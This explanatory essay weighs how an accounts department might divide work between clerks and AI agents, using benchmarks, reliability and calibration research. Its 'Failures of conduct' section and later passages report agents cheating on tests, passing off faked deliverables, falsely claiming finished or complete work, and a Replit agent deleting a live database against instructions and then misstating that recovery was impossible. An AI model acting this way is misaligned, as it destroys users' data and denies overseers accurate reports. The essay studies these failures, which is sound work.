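If the department could hire as many clerks as it liked, it could decide each task separately. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that, without limits on anyone's capacity, giving a task entirely to AI is optimal exactly when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is no higher than a person's. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and the agent costs almost nothing to run, clerks should handle every dispute and the agent should handle every reply. If the number of clerks is limited, some disputes will have to wait or go to the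 agent, even though a clerk would be worth the money.

People prevent the most failures on tasks where their success rate most exceeds the agent's, which may not be the tasks where the agent performs worst. Suppose the agent traces 40 percent of lost payments and a clerk traces 42 percent. Assigning the clerk to this task would prevent only 2 failures per 100, far fewer than assigning the clerk to disputes. The department therefore needs to measure its clerks' success rates, which it may never have done, as well as the agent's.

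To assign the work, the organization only has to know that the gap between the clerk and the agent is much smaller for replies than for disputes, which a few hundred cases of each should show. It doesn't need to measure every rate precisely. Reliably detecting a difference between 99 and 98 percent would take about 2,300 replies each from the clerk and the agent.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people will always have work worth doing. In trade, the weaker country still has something to sell because the stronger one doesn't have enough labor to make everything, but a company that needs more work from an agent can run more copies of it. If a new version of the agent succeeded on 97 percent of disputes, the clerk's only remaining advantage would be the one point on replies, worth 75 cents an hour.

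### Differences within a task

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that people are wrong to decide what to automate only by comparing who predicts better. An agent may be much less reliable on some cases of a task than on others. Suppose half of 100 disputes are simple disagreements about quantities, where the agent succeeds 94 percent of the time, and half are about contract terms, where it succeeds 46 percent of the time, for an average of 70 percent. If the clerk succeeds on 95 percent of both kinds but has time for only 50 disputes, taking 50 at random would prevent about 12 failures, while taking the 50 contract disputes would prevent about 24.

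To do that, someone has to sort the disputes before anyone works on them, and the department has to know how reliable the agent is on each kind. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm for when that reliability is unknown. It divides a fixed amount of human checking among many tasks and learns along the way where the AI most needs checking. Methods of this type give some extra checking to tasks with little data so far, so the department's clerks would spend part of their time on cases that turn out to be fine.

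An organization can also let the agent decide when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) tested four models on tasks where either the AI or a human had the shorter route to the goal. When the human's route was shorter, Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT 5.6 Sol involved the human in 82.5 percent of their first decisions, and Command A+ did so in 77.5 percent. When the routes were equally long, these three models almost always acted alone. They clearly responded to who had the advantage, but they still kept control about a fifth of the time when the human had the shorter route. An agent would probably find it harder to recognize a clerk's advantage in a dispute than a shorter route.

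### What the assignment does to people's jobs

A clerk who used to handle a mix of replies, invoices and disputes might now handle only disputes. The 95 percent figure came from the old job and may not hold in the new one. Clerks who no longer read ordinary invoices may become slower to notice an unusual one, and arguing with suppliers all day is tiring.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject lists like Fitts's for this kind of reason. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills, so designers can't move a task from one column to the other and assume that the rest stays the same. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Their criticism of fixed assignments is fair, but a manager still has to decide who should handle tomorrow's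 disputes. The department could use the calculation to make a first assignment, then measure the clerks' success rates again after a few months.

Managers may also care whether people like the work. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 800 people played the role of a manager assigning projects to a human or an AI. They saw how accurate each was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with other work, on a scale up to 100. In the first experiment, it took about 3.5 points of enjoyment on average to outweigh one percentage point of accuracy. In the second, it took 3.0 points for low-stakes projects and 6.1 for high-stakes ones.

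At the average rate, the clerk's one-point advantage on replies would matter less than a mild dislike of writing them. The 25-point advantage on disputes would outweigh any dislike below about 86 points, and if the stakes were high, it would outweigh any dislike on the scale. These rates come from online participants' choices about imaginary workers, and Collins and colleagues don't recommend any particular rate.

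When 21 language models were given the same choices, the stakes affected most models' choices much more than they affected people's. For high-stakes projects, 11 of the models in effect gave enjoyment no weight whenever it conflicted with accuracy. A company that uses an AI model to assign its work may therefore get a different balance between accuracy and enjoyment from the one its managers would choose.

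*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 844 work tasks. For nearly half of them, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. In the paper's own survey of 289 US adults, many were happy for an agent to do much of a task as long as a person kept the final say. A clerk might likewise want the agent to draft each settlement but not decide it. To judge that arrangement, the department would need to know how often the clerk and the agent succeed together, which it can't work out from the 95 percent and the 70 percent.

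## How agents perform and fail on realistic work

Several research groups have built large work-sample tests for AI agents, using tasks from real jobs or close imitations of them. The best agents now pass about 10 to 54 percent of the tasks, depending on the kind of work and how strict the grading is.

### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects that professionals on the freelance platform Upwork had already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the same deliverables as the professional. Three people then compare the two versions and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's.

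The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because early agents failed nearly every project. Evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed every time.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* from the Center for AI Safety, which built the test with Scale AI. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November, lists a score of 41.3 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test has about 240 projects, so a score like this has a standard error of around 3 points, and a 20-point lead is very unlikely to be luck.

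The rise is due to changes in how the agents were run as well as to better models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 and take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticized its work until the result was good enough or the money ran out. A company that runs the same model on a smaller budget will probably get worse results.

The leaderboard gives only one rate per agent, but Scale Labs does describe where the early successes were. Agents did best at sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. Among the failures, 46 percent were of amateur quality, 36 percent were incomplete, 18 percent had corrupt or wrong files, and 15 percent were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. (Some failed in more than one way.)

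### Projects from 55 fields

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built *Agents' Last Exam*, a test led from the University of California, Berkeley, by asking more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The experts' results serve as the standard, and code does nearly all the grading. Many tasks give no credit unless the agent meets a certain condition. For instance, an agent that programs a milling machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, its score depends on how closely the finished part matches the expert's.

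An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. In June 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, passed 24 percent of the public tasks, and no agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest. Sun and colleagues also compared fields, using average scores that include partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both scored between 55 and 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, 50 to 55 percent in business and law, and below 25 percent in education. The two models had similar strengths and weaknesses to each other, as did the six models that Prunty and colleagues profiled.

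Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They think the agent mostly lacked specialist knowledge. It tended to write a quick script where an expert would have used the industry's software.

Scores have since risen here too. Opus 5.5 leads the original-task leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* with 38.2 percent, having passed 54 percent of the easiest group and 16 percent of the hardest. On a revised set of tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5 percent and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9 percent. Some of that apparent progress comes from the new tasks, since the older GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2 percent on the original set and 42.6 percent on the revised one.

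An agent that fails a task has often done much of it correctly. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 percent of tasks but had an average score of 77.4 percent, so it must have earned about 58 percent of the credit on the tasks it failed. A dispute settlement that is 58 percent right may be useless until a clerk has found the mistakes.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can complete. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the method in three steps. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take from seconds to many hours. They estimate how an AI model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance crosses a threshold, usually 50 percent. A simple curve of this kind is

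P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

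The model fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an accounts manager can safely delegate anything shorter than three working days. If we assume that the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a fifth as long (5.4 hours), then β on the curve above is about 0.86, and the model reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take a person 8 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR also found that performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

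The tasks are also mostly about software; METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes them as covering skills for research or software engineering. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found no tendency for agents to fail more often at work that took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A department's shortest tasks are therefore not necessarily the safest to delegate.

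### Scores by type of office work

Some newer tests come closer to the work of an accounts department. AutomationBench, which *ShellBench* (2026) describes briefly, has 600 public business workflows across 47 simulated applications. Its designers planted misleading records and company rules in the workflows, and code checks whether the final state is correct. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95 percent of the grading criteria. Snorkel AI lists the leaders of several other tests, shown here with the ones already described.

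| Type of work | Test | Best listed score | Leading model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 53.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Experts' projects in 55 fields | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 47.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Legal workflows | SnorkelLegal | 46.0% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Freelance projects | Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Fable 5.2 |
| Insurance underwriting | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | 30.5% | Grok 4.7 |
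| Financial workflows | SnorkelFinance 2.0 | 25.1% | Grok 4.6 |
| Financial models in spreadsheets | MBABench 2.0 | 15.8% | Astra |
| Tax assignments | DAYJOB: Tax | 10.8% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

The spread between 10.8 and 53.9 percent partly reflects different pass marks and different sets of models, so it can't be read as a profile of one agent. Still, three of the four lowest results are on financial work, which is a reason for concern about delegating bookkeeping to agents.

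The leading models come from four developers, and no model is best at every type of work. Sonnet 5.5 narrowly beat the larger Opus 5.5 on tax. A company's choice among the top models may well depend on the type of work, as one would expect from range restriction.

### The supplier-invoice study

The closest match to the accounts department is a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-written by Teo. Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* describes a system of agents built with an unnamed company that handles over $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. The agents investigate invoice errors and pass a case to a person when they can't resolve it. Teo and a colleague tested four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

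Of the 44 invoices, the premium combination resolved 91 percent without human help, a budget combination 95 percent, and a mid-priced one 100 percent. Every failure occurred when deciding whether an invoice duplicated an earlier one, which required weighing five competing rules at once. Teo thinks the strongest model deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches.

The premium combination failed four times and the mid-priced one never failed. If the two were equally good, all four failures would still fall on the same combination one time in eight, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The measure also favors agents that settle doubtful cases themselves, because an agent that refers a possible duplicate to a clerk gets no credit for resolving it, even though asking a clerk costs far less than paying a supplier twice.

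The study shows quite well that a combined system can behave differently from its parts. When the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper one to read the documents, the system used about 68 percent more computing per invoice, because the agent had to clean up messier text before it could start. Adding a supervising agent that could send work back made the system slower and no more accurate.

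### Failures of conduct

An agent that can't do a task may say so, as a clerk usually would, but it may also hand in work that only looks finished. In one freelance project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made the picture with an image generator instead. In a task from Agents' Last Exam, an agent had to choose between two readers' markings on nine chest X-rays. It delivered all three required files, with an entry for every case, but it looked at only a few of the images in detail, settled the rest from coordinates and rules of thumb, and scored 0.33.

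Another AI system may not catch such work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. To spot the bathroom picture, a judge would have to open the 3D file and inspect it, and agents are weak at that kind of software use. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

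In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent did a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. They excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a programming problem. They used 163,487 Reddit posts to draw up 23 types of failure in seven groups, then had a language model find 6,623 instances.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
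| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Gets a plan approved, then does something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports updating a file it never changed |
| Overstepping authority | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social failures | 6.8% | Gives a wrong answer with great confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Reveals other customers' names |
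| Meeting the measure but missing the point | 1.9% | Marks support tickets resolved before the customer agrees |

There were 301 complaints about agents that stopped too early, 276 about agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 81 about agents that asked unnecessarily. These counts are weak evidence of how often each failure happens, because most of the posts came from programmers and people post about what annoys or alarms them.

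Mittal and colleagues therefore showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which they had encountered. Their answers had almost no correlation with the Reddit counts (0.03). Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent give in to them despite the evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Only 4 of 17 had seen an agent satisfy the measure of success without achieving the intended goal. Participants also rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so the last figure may be low because some people didn't notice the failure.

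Models differ enormously in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with results from its own tests in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These cheating rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios and won't carry over to invoices, but they aren't determined by ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score almost the same on Agents' Last Exam, yet one cheated five times as often as the other. Grok 4.7, which leads the underwriting test, cheated in half its runs. Competence scores don't show this, so an aptitude profile needs a separate entry for conduct.

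Several of these failures occurred together in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data couldn't be restored, but he was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

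In Mittal and colleagues' terms, the agent violated an instruction, took a serious step without asking and misrepresented the state of the system. It had no trouble with the technical part and would have scored full marks on a test of writing database commands.

### How well the tests predict work elsewhere

No publisher of these tests seems to have checked agents' scores against how well the agents later performed at a company. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that such tests mainly show whether an agent completes the work and how well, and show much less about whether a company can rely on it in operation.

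An agent's scores can differ greatly even between tests that look alike. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 82 percent of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typed commands. On the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that agents could also attempt with typed commands, it passed 23.3 percent. A buyer couldn't have guessed the second score from the first. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower score to longer and harder tasks.

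Success rates can also differ widely between divisions of the same company. At the company Teo studied, one regional division already processes 97 percent of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67 percent, so a single published success rate is unlikely to be accurate for both. Teo attributes the difference to ordinary complications such as suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that the existing systems can't handle.

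The tests omit some kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, and supplier disputes consist largely of such contact. Because the tasks are so self-contained, Brand and Burnham don't think even high scores would mean that agents could take over whole professions.

Model rankings are more likely than success rates to carry over to a company's own work, because scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. A company could therefore reasonably use the published tests to shortlist three or four models to try on its own invoices.

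### Whether progress will make profiles unnecessary

Measuring agents' aptitudes may be a waste of effort if agents soon become good at everything. People who expect that can point to a strong record of progress outpacing forecasts. In June 2026 Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the Remote Labor Index at Scale AI, said of future scores, "I wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump" (quoted in Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026)). The best score was then 4.2 percent. It nearly quadrupled within weeks and is now ten times what it was in June. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher also found forecasts from January 2026 much too conservative only a month later.

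An accounts department may gain little from a month of profiling an agent that its vendor will soon replace. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year. Gans's model also gives this view some support, since an organization with a fixed tolerance for error can eventually stop worrying about most gaps.

One answer is that the gains are themselves uneven. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 with its predecessor, Fable 5.1:

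| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fall in failures or lost credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 52% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 29% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 12% |

The new release improved the agent's work with charts much more than its briefings, so its abilities are still uneven, and the old profile is no longer accurate. A department that kept the agent away from charts because of that profile should reconsider.

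Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* makes a similar point about an earlier release. Fable 5 solved 57.8 percent of Toloka's enterprise tasks in all five attempts, nearly 8 points more than any other model, but Toloka says the model's blind spots remained. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI models, so it has an interest in finding blind spots.

If every release cut failures on freelance projects by the same 29 percent, it would take seven or eight more releases to bring the failure rate from 59 percent down to 5. At the current pace of releases, that might not take many years, but nobody knows whether later cuts would be as easy as the first. Even a 5 percent failure rate is too high for an agent that pays suppliers.

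Agents' conduct may not improve as quickly as their ability. Mittal and colleagues found that between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of complaints about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 percent, while the share about agents continuing or stopping at the wrong time grew. They suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them larger tasks, where other things go wrong. If that's right, then as agents improve, organizations keep giving them tasks on which the agents have no track record.

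The argument that progress will make profiling unnecessary is most convincing for easy, common tasks. The accounts department may soon have an agent that reads invoices so well that nobody needs to profile it for that task. For disputes, the department would still have to test whether the agent's failure rate had fallen below what the company can tolerate.

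## Whether an agent's failures can be foreseen

A department needs to know which invoices its agent will fail on, as well as how often it fails, so that a clerk can check those invoices. Suppose two agents each match 80 of 100 invoices correctly. One always fails on the same 20, which all involve part deliveries. The other has an 80 percent chance of matching any given invoice correctly, so it fails on a different set of about 20 each time.

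Both agents would get about the same score on a benchmark, but only the steady agent's errors are predictable enough for the department to plan around.

Running the erratic agent twice would reveal some of its errors. One run would succeed and the other fail on 32 percent of invoices (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and a clerk could check the invoices where the answers differ. Both runs would fail on another 4 percent. Running the steady agent twice would reveal none of its errors, because it makes the same mistakes both times. The department can run an agent twice only on work that has no immediate consequences, such as matching, and not on payments.

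### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of such differences. The measures are based on four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't certify a system on its average performance.

| Dimension | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs |
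| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 percent.

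Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, many of which involve browsing the web or working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tool calls fail at random.

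### The arithmetic of repeated runs

To measure outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take an agent's success rate p over repeated runs of one task and calculate

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The score comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance is largest (0.25) when p is one half. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The agent's overall score is the average over all the tasks.

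The erratic agent's consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, while the steady agent's is 1. If runs are independent, the erratic agent has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of matching a given invoice correctly five times in a row. The steady agent would do so on 80 percent of invoices. Most real agents are probably between the two. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting how often all of an agent's repeated trials succeed, which would distinguish these two agents.

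Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is, because a short series can come out all successes by luck. With k independent runs, the average measured score is

true score + (1 − true score) / k

The erratic agent would therefore score about 0.49 in a five-run test, not 0.36. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across all 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Correcting for the small number of runs would lower that range to roughly 0.44 to 0.84. The researchers also turned off random sampling in the models that allow it, so agents in ordinary use may vary more.

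An inaccurate agent can still get a high consistency score. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded 16.7 percent of the time and scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. An agent that succeeded 50.3 percent of the time scored 0.55.

### Measuring stated confidence

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They measured calibration by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence c with its success rate y:

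calibration = 1 − Σ (group's share of tasks) × |y − c|

The AUROC again measures discrimination. Here it is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. In the form used here, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

Suppose an agent matches eight of ten invoices correctly. The table shows how it would score with two sets of confidence ratings, counting ties as half.

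| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on all ten | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on the eight correct matches, 75% on the two wrong ones | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

With the second set of ratings, a clerk could catch both errors by checking every match rated below 90 percent, even though 75 percent is far too high a rating for a wrong match.

### Two years of results

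Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, and the worst-affected agent kept only 76 percent of its normal accuracy. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds, which are a concern for an accounts department.

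Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the lowest-confidence tasks helped most models no more than setting aside tasks at random.

Across both benchmarks in the tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, but its discrimination was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.81 (higher is better here), while forecasting an 80 percent chance of success for every task would have scored 0.84. Only three of the 15 agents gave ratings that beat a constant forecast of their own average success rate. For the other 12, a department would have done better to rely on the average success rate from its own tests.

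Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect. They also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Their results don't include the newest models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

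*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts in more detail on 100 programming tasks. One copy of a model tried to solve each task, and another estimated the chance that the solution would work. The second copy gave its estimate before the work began, at three points along the way, or after seeing the finished code. It could read files but couldn't run tests.

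| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters of the way through | Forecast after the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts agents made after the work were 34 to 55 points too high. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest forecasts and the lowest success rate, so these forecasts are a poor basis for choosing between agents.

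Confidence fell as the work went on, but the drop gave little warning of failure because it was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. By the last checkpoint, Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic.

Seeing the finished code didn't seem to improve the forecasts either. Discrimination was slightly better before the work than after it for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.64 against 0.55 for Opus 4.5. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the model's confidence instead of prompting it to assess the task's difficulty. In one case, the model forecast a 45 percent chance of success before the work because the solution would require the exact name of a setting. After seeing the code, it raised the forecast to 82 percent, but the code failed.

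With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts made before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. The forecasts could therefore be worthless or moderately useful, but the overconfidence is much too large to be due to chance.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

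Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a solution worked. Among failed solutions, the share given at least a 70 percent chance fell from 72 to 45 percent. For one faulty fix, the estimate was 85 percent after an ordinary review and 25 percent after a review that looked for bugs and found that another part of the program would drop the new field.

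For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting instruction lowered confidence by 11 points on good solutions and 12 on bad ones, so it made the model more cautious but no better at finding failures. A simple statistical correction of the original forecasts gave much better calibration. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad solutions than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 16 against 8 for Opus 4.5. These differences would be a real improvement, but again they weren't statistically significant. Each bug-hunting review cost 52 cents, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary one.

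Asking several models for their opinion may not help much. In 87 percent of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether a solution would succeed, but they were right in only 13 percent of those. When told to look for bugs, they agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those. A department that treated agreement between models as confirmation would usually have been wrong.

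### Results on newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on tasks done by typing commands. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73 percent of the tasks in the easier benchmark, so it could have overestimated by at most 27 points there, which may partly explain why its errors look much smaller than those in the programming study.

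GLM-5.2 was also fairly good at recognizing successful work. Suvarna and colleagues gave it 32 attempts by a small model at each task and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded. Its choice was right 65 percent of the time on the easier benchmark, compared with 42 percent for a random choice and 85 percent for a perfect one. So a model's judgment of finished work can help choose among attempts, even if its confidence is too high.

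An agent may be too optimistic about whether it will succeed and too pessimistic about how long the work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked recent agents, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, how long tasks would take them, and the estimates were mostly too long.

An agent's statement that it has finished is even less informative than a confidence rating. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered websites to make tasks harder. Four of six text-based agents declared almost every run finished, but 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65 percent of runs finished, and more than half of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return a purchase, received a forged message that the return had gone through,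 and stopped without checking the order.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 68 percent of runs, the agent didn't read every file. In 80 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. An accounts department can check the scaffold's log to see which invoices the agent opened, rather than rely on the agent's report.

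### Estimating confidence from the whole run

Researchers can estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its steps instead of asking the agent how confident it is. The simplest way is to multiply the probabilities that each step is right. If each of 20 steps has an estimated 98 percent chance of being right, the product is 67 percent. If the true figure is 96 percent, the product is only 44 percent, so a small error in each estimate becomes a large one over a long run.

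The steps also affect one another. An agent that misreads an invoice at the start may base every later decision on the wrong amount, while one that reads it correctly is more likely to get the later steps right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that if early successes make later ones more likely, multiplying the steps' overall success rates underestimates the chance that the whole run succeeds. Pan and colleagues likewise advise against multiplying the reliabilities of several agents without evidence that the agents fail independently, since agents built on the same model often fail together.

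*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) looks for patterns across the whole run instead. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. The method summarizes these probabilities in 48 numbers that measure, for example, how much the probabilities vary within a step and how they change from one step to the next. It uses runs with known outcomes to learn which patterns go with success. The table compares the version that selects only the most useful numbers with asking the agent.

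| Benchmark | Calibration error, asking the agent | Calibration error, whole run | Discrimination, asking the agent | Discrimination, whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the hardest benchmark, the calibration error almost disappeared, but discrimination hardly improved. When an agent fails nearly everything, a method can become well calibrated just by predicting a low chance of success for every run.

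Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while working, to tell its successes from its failures. In nine combinations of model and task, the better of their two methods reached a discrimination of 0.70 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a simple average of the text probabilities. They tested only small models with public weights. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal states, and many vendors don't reveal the text probabilities either. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the text of a run, so it could be used with closed models.

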